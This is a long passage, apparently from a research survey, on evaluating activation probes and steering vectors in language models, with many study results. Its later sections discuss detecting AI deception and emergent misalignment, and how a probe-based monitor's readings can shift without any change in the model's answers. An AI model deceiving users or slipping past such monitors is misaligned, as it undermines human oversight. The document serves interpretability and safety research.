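The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050 for half the alarms to be right. Under the normal distributions above, a readout with an AUROC of 0.95 has only 50% recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 5% of its alarms are right.

Low false-alarm rates also take a lot of data to measure. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 candid replies, so a test of that size with no false alarms barely rules out a rate of 1%.

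Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who reads only flagged responses finds one real case in about 12, compared with one in 1,000 without the detector. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* combines probes that use little compute with monitors that use more, for a similar reason. But if the detector automatically blocked every response it flagged, it would block more than ten harmless responses for every one it blocked correctly.

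### Held-out examples and new conditions

As with the choice of layer, all these figures should come from examples that were not used to fit the probe or choose its settings. How the examples are divided also matters. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs safe requests with unsafe ones in similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos kept each type of safe prompt in the same group as its unsafe counterpart, trained the probe on seven of the eight groups, and tested it on the eighth, whose alarming words were not in the training data.

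Holding out each group in turn gives eight results, but any two of them share six of their seven training groups. Tsatsos points out that the usual confidence interval is therefore too narrow, because it assumes the results are independent. In the sycophancy set, all versions of the Great Wall question should also be kept together, in either the training data or the test data, so that the test doesn't repeat wording from training.

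Held-out examples from the same source still resemble the training data, so researchers also need to test on a different kind of data (distribution shift). Tsatsos tested probes on 2,474 prompts from two other collections. The probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, which suggests that they partly respond to whether a prompt sounds harmful. A sycophancy probe might similarly flag a warm but honest reply, and only a test set with such replies would reveal this.

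A probe can separate prompts about as well in a model derived from the one it was trained on. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unaltered, to chat and reasoning models trained from them. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. Part of the rotation was probably into directions along which the prompts hardly vary, which would have little effect on the probe's scores. The threshold still needs to be checked separately in the new model, for the reason given above.

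### Arbitrary labels

A detector can pass these tests because of a flaw in the procedure, for example if test examples leaked into the training set. A simple check is to shuffle the training labels and run everything again. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that distinguished ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time. With shuffled labels it scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so there was no sign of such a leak. This check is easy to pass, though, because memorising labels assigned at random to each example can't help a probe classify new examples.

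In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a harder check, using part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their arbitrary tags, which, unlike memorising shuffled labels, also helps on new sentences. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

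A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point lead on the real tags may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but was less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may be more accurate simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

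Current studies adapt the idea to the shortcut that seems most likely. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their accuracy. For sycophancy, one could shuffle labels separately among replies that agree with the user and among replies that disagree. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could use only whether a reply agrees, so its AUROC would measure how well agreement alone predicts the labels.

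*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task's arbitrary labels comes from the probe alone. The method it tested reached 74.48% on arbitrary part-of-speech tags, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although other evidence suggested the opposite. A hidden state that clearly identifies the word already contains most of what the control task requires. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states than as an absolute measure of what a representation contains.

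### Networks with random weights

Instead of changing the labels, one can change the network. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, and then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

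Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and 100 allow one just below 0.01.

Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed a trend in the expected direction. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is already in the initial token vectors, since knowing that a word is "the" is nearly enough to know its part of speech, and it survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, a sycophancy probe could tell "Yes" from "No" in an untrained network.

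What a randomisation test shows depends on which weights are randomised. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues used a probe to predict the coordinates of places from their names in the small language model Pythia-160M. They randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38% after the random layers, but rose slightly after the trained ones. The trained layers therefore add some geographical structure, but most of what the probe recovers is already in the token vectors. Randomising the token vectors as well would have hidden this distinction.

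Méloux and colleagues distinguish several kinds of error in interpretability results that need different checks. One is estimation error, where a different sample or random seed would give a different result. Using a BERT with random weights and 300 reviews, they found many components of the hidden states that correlated "significantly" with sentiment, because they had tested so many without correcting for it. Held-out data and shuffled labels guard against this. Another is a mismatch between measurement and claim. A probe's accuracy may show that sentiment can be read from a layer, but not that the model worked out the sentiment there. Comparisons with random networks and with classifiers that don't use hidden states help check for this mismatch.

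### Classifiers that see only the text

The usual text-only baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, with less weight given to words that appear in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and always guessing the more common class.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), hidden-state probes detected sycophancy only slightly better than word counts did. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, word counts detected sycophancy about facts with an AUROC of 0.97 and sycophancy about opinions with 0.91, which is 0.01–0.03 below the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, word counts reached 0.88 and 0.84, which is 0.03–0.08 below the probes. Most of what the probes detected could therefore be detected from the wording of the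 replies, which is a problem with the stimulus set as much as with the probes.

Hidden states do better than word counts where meaning depends on how words combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment from hidden states and 0.83 from word counts, which can't handle phrases such as "not bad". In *From Encoding to Generation*, word counts identified 54.6% of emotions, and a probe on the initial token vectors scored within 0.1 points of that. A probe on a later layer identified 63.6%. Its nine-point gain over word counts is much smaller than its lead over guessing.

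In Tsatsos's results, the probes' lead over the best text-only classifier depended heavily on the test. The lead was 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 on the other collections.

Comparing a probe with a text classifier only tests how easily the information can be extracted. For a given model, the text so far determines the hidden state, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle work out from the text anything the hidden state contains. A weak classifier makes any probe look good. The result also depends on which text the classifier sees. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did only slightly better than a classifier given the prompt when they were applied before the model reasoned, and much better when applied afterwards. The paper concludes that further information about the decision appears during reasoning.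 But the classifier saw only the prompt, and some of that information may have been in the reasoning the model wrote.

### What hidden states add to the output

Besides the text, a developer who monitors a chatbot can often see the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses these signals.

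One study's baseline combined five sources: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the full text, the generation signals (token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers), and the prompt. A separate classifier scored each source, and a second-level classifier combined the scores. The study then added a score from the hidden states as a sixth source and measured how much the AUROC rose. It tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on cybersecurity questions. One task was multiple choice. In the other, which was open-ended, the models had to recall identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an error meant giving an identifier that didn't exist.

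| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states alone were the better detector in the open-ended task, with AUROCs above 0.9, but they added almost nothing to the baseline there because it was already close to the maximum of 1. As a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, the gains were much more similar, at about 14% in the open-ended task and 16–17% in multiple choice. The baseline may have performed well partly because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The results therefore don't show how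 either detector would perform on new identifiers.

Weakening the baseline made the hidden states look far more valuable. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from the multiple-choice task, the gain from using hidden states rose to 0.26 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama, even though the combined detector became slightly worse. A study that used only the weaker baseline could have reported these gains as a major advantage of looking inside the model.

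Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, found a much larger advantage in a different problem. They studied decision models, which choose an AI agent's next action from a short list, based on the goal, the agent's record of its past actions, and the current state of the phone, simulated household (ALFWorld) or online shop (WebShop). Sometimes an action fails silently, so the record lists the Wi-Fi as turned on while the screen shows it is off. The researchers built matched versions of 1,235 decision points, varying the record and the current state separately. When a step had failed but was recorded as successful, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53–100% of cases.

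The hidden states nonetheless distinguished success from failure. The most informative comparison uses only phone cases in which the record claims success, so that optimistic wording can't reveal the answer. In these cases, the models' own output scores reached an AUROC of 0.51–0.61, barely better than chance, while linear probes reached 0.74–0.79 on apps they had not seen. In the household and shop cases, the probes scored 1.00, but so did a text classifier, because failures left standard phrases in the text. The phone result is stronger evidence because a text classifier scored 0.59 across all phone cases, while the probes scored 0.77–0.80.

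These probes transferred poorly. One trained on artificial template states scored only 0.63 on real phone screens. In live tests, the team used a probe to block purchases and other final decisions when the preceding step seemed to have failed. A probe fitted to the constructed examples blocked 95% of purchases in the online shop and cut the agent's success rate from 8.5% to 2.5%. A probe fitted to 480 states recorded from the agent itself raised success to 13.5%, while blocking at random about as often gave 4.5%. The best thresholds for the probability of success were 0.158 in the household and 0.229 in the shop, well below the intuitive 0.5.

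The household tests also show the reverse of the base-rate problem, where an accurate detector adds little because most alarms would be right anyway. The researchers made 30% of actions fail, and 80% of the steps that the detector checked followed a real failure. Blocking at random raised success from 42.5% to 58.2%, close to the 61.2% reached with the probe.

The two studies seem to disagree mainly because their comparisons differ. Li and colleagues measured what hidden states add to a strong combination of signals, whereas Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared a probe with the output score and a word-count classifier separately. On phones, the probes' lead over the output score was 0.16–0.24, about the same as Li and colleagues' gain after they weakened their baseline. The tasks also differ. When a model invents an identifier, its uncertainty often shows in its probabilities and varying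 answers. In the phone cases, the evidence of failure was in the input and reached the middle layers, but the record determined the output. Hidden states should add most where the output doesn't reflect something the model has represented, which may include sycophancy against the model's own knowledge.

Even on phones, a model that reads the text can match the probe if it is fine-tuned. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned one decision model on phone examples, and its output then reached an AUROC of 0.84 on cases with a true or false claim of success, compared with 0.74 for the probe on the original model. The probe's practical advantage was that it needed a few hundred labelled states and no change to the model, whereas fine-tuning used thousands of examples and did not carry over to the household or shop settings.

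A third study gives more support to Li and colleagues. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters had solved hard maths problems. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided beforehand to count only a lead of at least 0.05, which the probes did not reach. Adding the probes' scores to the text classifier did improve it, so the scores contained some information that the eleven features did not.

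The team also looked for the step at which a solution went wrong for good. They restarted the model from successive points in each failed solution and noted the point from which it almost never reached the right answer. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find this step did not beat a rule based only on the solution's length in any of ten runs. However, the labels came from few restarts, and for about half the solutions the hidden state stored for the final step belonged to an earlier step. The result is therefore evidence against these probes, but only weak evidence that the step can't be found from hidden states.

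### Several explanations for the same readings

Subhnil and colleagues also found that two probes applied to the same hidden states can show opposite patterns. They compared solutions ruined by a single step with "near misses", which the model could still have rescued at every point tested. In the larger model, a probe trained on whether the final answer was right gave the ruined solutions the higher score 76% of the time, which would suggest that the model was more confident in them. A probe trained on success rates after restarts did so only 40% of the time. The probes differed in several ways besides their training labels, so the labels may not fully explain the disagreement. Still, either probe alone could have supported a plausible account of which failures the model detects.

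Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem with such findings. It means that several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. In a toy version of the sycophancy set, let the first coordinate of a hidden state record whether the reply is false and the second whether it goes against the model's knowledge. If every sycophantic reply is (1, 1) and every candid one is (0, 0), the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) all have a perfect AUROC. Adding an honest mistake, at (1, 0), will separate them, because it scores high on the first direction and zero on the second. Adding more sycophantic and candid replies of the same kind won't, even if it narrows the confidence interval.

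Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits, rather than only the one the method returned. They would reduce the number by restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance to simple probes, or by requiring the model to do more. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. In their smallest example, two parts of a system, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly, and they are equally simple. Showing that both parts matter requires switching on A alone while the input is off, then doing the same with B, and checking the output each time.

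## Testing whether the feature influences behaviour

A direction can rank every reply correctly and still have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state records whether a reply is false, another records whether it will please the user, and the later layers use only the second. If the false replies in the data are exactly the ones that please the user, a probe on either coordinate has a perfect AUROC, but only a change to the second coordinate affects the output.

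In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they located the property's direction with a linear probe, removed it from the hidden states and measured how the model's performance changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to that performance.

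### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment, which support different conclusions.

| Evidence | Experiment | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Score new texts along the direction | The direction predicts the concept |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or weaken the feature and compare with an unmodified run | Changing the feature changes behaviour |
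| Termination | Remove the feature and measure the loss of performance | The model needs the feature for the task |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then put back only the feature | The feature is enough to restore the behaviour |

Manipulation usually means steering along the direction v:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Termination uses ablation, which subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along v:

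h′ = h − (hᵀv/|v|²)v

The state h = (2, 1, −1) scores 2.0 along the earlier toy direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Steering with α = 3 changes the state to (3.8, 3.4, −1), which scores 5.0. Ablation changes it to (0.8, −0.6, −1), which scores 0.

A score of 0 isn't necessarily neutral. In the earlier example, where candid replies average 10 and sycophantic ones 12, ablation puts both kinds ten or more standard deviations below their averages. The model might then do badly because its hidden state is strange, not because it has lost information about sycophancy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses a variant called projection steering, which moves the score to a chosen target T. For a v of length 1, the formula is

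h′ = h + (T − vᵀh)v

With T = 11, this would erase the difference between candid and sycophantic replies and keep the score in its usual range.

Recovery is hard to test. If a researcher removes the component of a hidden state along v and then adds the same component back, this restores the original hidden state, so performance must recover. The test is informative only if the first step also removes whatever else in the hidden state represents the concept, and researchers seldom know what that is.

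### The utility experiment

Zou and colleagues ran the first three tests on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, using the scenario pairs from ETHICS. They tested the utility directions from the four calculations compared earlier and from the "Love" minus "Hate" shortcut.

For correlation, they measured how often each direction identified the more pleasant scenario in the test pairs. For manipulation, they cut 250 test scenarios partway through and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once while steering towards high utility and once towards low utility. A separate sentiment model scored both continuations, and a direction succeeded on a scenario if the high-utility continuation scored higher. For termination, they ablated each direction and measured the drop in accuracy.

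Logistic regression classified the scenarios best, but steering with its direction produced little or no change in behaviour. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction did well at classification and steering, yet removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. PCA and k-means had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall. A researcher who had run only the classification test would have chosen the logistic-regression direction.

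The manipulation result is weaker than it looks because the test measures sentiment rather than utility. A cheerful sentence about losing one's savings would get a high sentiment score, and so might a string of compliments that doesn't continue the story. The test also records only which continuation scored higher, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction may have succeeded just by making affectionate words more likely, which would also explain why the model could judge scenarios equally well without it. A more direct test would steer the model while asking it which of two situations is better.

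### Why a good detector can steer badly

As the section on computing directions explained, a classifier plays down noisy directions even when the concept shifts the hidden state along them. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, add an explanation based on what the later layers do with a push. They define a concept by a set of tokens that express it and ask how much a small step along v raises the total probability of those tokens. The answer is approximately a product of three factors:

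σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in every token's output score. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σₚ and the correlation Corrₚ are taken over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much a step along v changes the output. In the four models tested, most of the sensitivity lay in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. A probe can be accurate using the other 99%. For steps of equal length, difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions.

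The second factor, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. If a push raises one token's output score by a small amount δ, its probability p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ for a token at 50% probability, but only about 0.01δ for one at 1%. A null result may therefore mean that the test prompt gave the model no natural opportunity to express the concept.

The third factor, alignment, is whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others, and it varies with the context. Shafran and Geva use the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and steer towards green. The last token has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but steering at the word "green" has 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as steering at the last token, because alignment is 0.88 at "green" and 0.14 at the last token.

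All three factors need to be high for steering to work well. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to 128 high-capacity directions. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering scores improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The restricted probes often steered as well as the difference in means, so much of the original probes' weakness at steering came from relying on information that hardly affected the output.

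Steering along the difference in means can also fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about invented places and events, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. From layer 5 onwards, the model's hidden states perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, yet it made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones. Steering along the difference in means made the model refuse less often, so it fabricated more.

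This failure is not very surprising, because the direction represents a concept, that a name is unfamiliar, rather than the function of refusing to answer. The signal for "invented" was already present in all the fabricated answers and hadn't prevented them, so there was little reason to expect that strengthening it would. The direction that did produce refusals was nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, with a cosine of −0.06.

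Galeone and colleagues studied another behaviour, in which the model normally wraps JSON data in extra formatting marks. They subtracted the output weights for those marks from the output weights for an opening brace. The resulting direction both distinguished wrapped from clean output and, when added to the hidden state, removed the marks from every answer, although the added vector was only 0.6% of the hidden state's length.

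Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detector and a steering direction does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Even for formatting, a direction computed from hidden states was nearly perpendicular to the one that successfully steered it. Detectors can also differ from each other, as two that separated invented from real entities almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11.

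Classifiers can sometimes steer well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* studied conflicting instructions, such as a request for JSON and another for plain text. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the average of several logistic-regression probes, one for each kind of conflict, had a success rate of 0.530. Steering with a difference in means adjusted for the spread of the data, which in theory should separate the classes best, had a success rate of 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Averaging may have helped by cancelling out quirks of the individual probes.

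### Removing part of a feature

A direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had to judge statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how strongly they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about 2.

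They then ablated equal numbers of features from different groups. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In a stricter version, they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, and the gap shrank to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

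Part of this gap comes from how the features were selected, since the first group contains only features that affect the output. The more informative result is that the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as far as the shared features did, while changing fewer answers. If a monitor used this probe, its reading could therefore rise or fall considerably with little change in what the model was about to answer.

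The direction of the changes also matters. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Removing the features affected which word the model chose but did not make it honest, since its accuracy under the deceptive instruction did not improve from 40%.

If ablating a feature doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may not use the feature, or other parts of the model may make up for its loss. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase that language from their output, so the direction was not their only representation of the language. Méloux and colleagues point to a related problem, the "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate for a removed component.

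### How reliable steering is

A strong enough push will change any model's output. In the example with averages of 10 and 12, adding 2 turns a typical candid score into a typical sycophantic one, but adding 20 produces a score of 30, which the model would never reach on its own. Its reaction to such a state is weak evidence of how it normally uses the feature. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. Steering clearly shifted probability to tokens outside that group only when it was strong enough to damage the text.

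A change in output is also weak evidence by itself that a feature influences behaviour in the intended way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a small study of models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make answers correct more often. The interventions ran as designed and changed the outputs, but they did not make the answers correct more often.

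Even at moderate strengths, steering can work on average but fail on many individual questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-in-means vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama2-7B-Chat. They measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between the two answers. Every way of building the vectors worked on average, but steering shifted the preference the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. If the effects were normally distributed, a third of them would be negative when the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations above zero.

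Two measurements of the training data predicted which datasets steering would work well on: how closely the differences within individual pairs aligned, and how cleanly the positive and negative examples separated along the average difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer treatment of the same experiments, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

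Braun and colleagues took hidden states at the answer, so their examples differed in what the model was doing, while the examples of Galeone and colleagues differed in the question. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Galeone and colleagues, who got perfect separation and the wrong effect. Good separation is more likely to predict successful steering when the contrast is between two behaviours. The evidence comes from one model and a choice between two answers, which is much easier to influence than several paragraphs of text.

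Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, examples and a completed answer. The vectors performed about equally well, even though those from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

### Different directions with the same effect

If nearly perpendicular vectors do the same thing, successful steering can't show which of them is the model's representation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so Jv₀ = 0. Then

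J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and, for small pushes, steering with v + v₀ gives the same output as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

They tested this on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed classifiers' ratings of the text by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared the difference in means with a PCA direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the ratings they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

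The argument has a gap because J differs for every input, and a vector is undetectable only if it is inert in every context. Shafran and Geva found that the directions that matter change considerably between contexts. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions from how little the hidden states varied along them, but they acknowledge that the directions with little variation may not be the ones to which the output is insensitive.

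Their measurements of the output scores also suggest that the vectors were not equivalent. For formality in Llama, steering with v moved the next-token scores by a distance of 119.1, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 64.4. They stress that this second shift is smaller than the 136.6 between steering with v and steering with a random vector, but switching to the random vector also removes v. If the random vector alone shifts the scores by 64.4, in a direction perpendicular to v's shift, the expected distance is √(119.1² + 64.4²) ≈ 135.4, almost exactly what they found. The added vector thus had about as much effect on the scores as any random vector of its length, and the classifiers didn't detect it. Two vectors with opposite tendencies could also get similar ratings if neither affected the rated trait much.

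A coarse measure of behaviour can't single out one direction, but more specific measures can narrow the choice. Suppose a vector makes a chatbot agree with users who are wrong. The vector might represent sycophancy, agreement or falsehood. Also testing it with users who are right would separate the last two, because a vector for agreement would leave correct answers correct, while one for falsehood should make the chatbot contradict the user. Distinguishing sycophancy from plain agreement would need a further test.

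Researchers also need to compare the vector with others of the same length. Galeone and colleagues tested 100 random directions and 10 built from irrelevant pairs of tokens, and none of them removed the formatting marks. But random vectors are a weak control, because only about 1% of a random vector's squared length falls in the small part of the space to which the output is sensitive. Comparing the vector with those for unrelated concepts is a stricter test.

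*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It studied models that had picked up unwanted behaviour in training, including putting code in unrelated answers. Steering a Qwen model with a direction mapped from a Gemma model reduced the number of responses with this unwanted code from 70 to 27 out of 115. But the mapped directions failed all the specificity tests, so the reduction may have occurred because Qwen is sensitive to any disturbance in that region, rather than because the two models share a feature. Directions computed within each model passed the tests.

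Another reason for caution is that a feature that responds to only one concept can affect others when steered. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluated features for sentiment, subject area, grammatical voice and tense together. Most features responded to only one concept, but steering a feature often affected several.

### When reading and steering disagree

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) successfully read a feature but found no matching effect on behaviour. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett computed the difference in means between settled and paper outcomes from 756 pairs of prompts in Gemma 3 4B. This difference separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including some written by another model.

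Before controls, an increase of one standard deviation along this direction predicted a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After controls for features of the prompt, such as the topic and the amount involved, the figure fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Steering towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but steering towards "paper" also raised it, by 12. The median change was zero in every case. Steering also disrupted the format of the answers. At one strength, nearly half the responses to one group of prompts did not contain exactly the two numbers requested.

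These results support the claim that the direction predicts whether an outcome is settled, and that adding it at layer 18 did not reliably change the model's bets. They don't show that the distinction has no effect on its bets. Even when the model only had to classify an outcome as settled or on paper, adding the direction raised the share it called settled only from 14% to 20%, so the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place. A median change of zero could also hide small changes in probability if the model tends to bet certain round numbers.

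Researchers can narrow these possibilities by replacing the whole hidden state with the one from the contrasting prompt. Galeone and colleagues did this for formatting at layers 20 to 25, and the marks disappeared in all ten trials. If the swap changes the behaviour and steering doesn't, the hidden state contains the relevant information but the direction captures it poorly. If the swap has no effect, the difference between the two prompts at that location doesn't influence the answer, and the researcher should test other layers or tokens before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.

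In the opposite case, a vector changes behaviour but predicts it poorly. For example, the refusal direction of Galeone and colleagues made the model refuse more often but was only a weak detector of invented entities. It came from the output weights for words such as "cannot", so it may act mainly by making those words more likely. A careful report would call it a vector that increases refusals and give the strength, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, the controls and the side effects. It would not call the vector the model's representation of ignorance, or use its score to judge whether the model knows an answer.

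## Reading truthfulness, honesty and deception

A lie detector for language models could look for false statements, statements the model represents as false, or attempts to mislead someone. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They say a model believes a claim, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital, to the extent that assuming it has this belief helps predict what it does.

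The table shows how truth, honesty and deception can come apart when a user asks about that capital.

| What the model does | Is the statement true? | Does the model represent it as true? | Is it trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "Sydney" by mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Says "Sydney" to mislead the user, while representing Canberra as the capital | No | No | Yes |
| Says "Canberra" to mislead the user, while wrongly representing Sydney as the capital | Yes | No | Yes |
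| Writes "Sydney" as a line for a story character who is bad at geography | No | No | No |
| Says that Sydney is the largest city, so that the user will take it for the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dataset of correct answers and deliberate lies contains none of the mixed cases, so a probe trained on it could be detecting the property in any of the three columns.

### The TruthfulQA gap

In 2023, Zou and colleagues scored three Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions in three ways. The first, standard scoring, takes the most probable answer option as the model's choice. For the second, they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness with one of seven expressions. They gave the expressions values from −1 to 1 and averaged these, weighting each by its probability. For the third, they read the model's hidden states along a truthfulness direction from Linear Artificial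 Tomography. The ranges below cover the three sources of examples compared earlier.

| Model size | Standard scoring | Asking the model | Reading hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the low standard scores were largely due to dishonesty, meaning the models knowingly gave answers that departed from their own concept of truth. They also suggested that larger models may be less honest, because standard scores, unlike the scores from asking, didn't rise with model size.

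Less dramatic explanations are possible. Standard scoring compares the probabilities of several pieces of text rather than recording what the model told anyone, and a misconception that people often repeat is probable text. Phrasing also affects an answer's probability, as does length, because every extra token lowers the total. A model can therefore assign a myth a high probability without asserting it.

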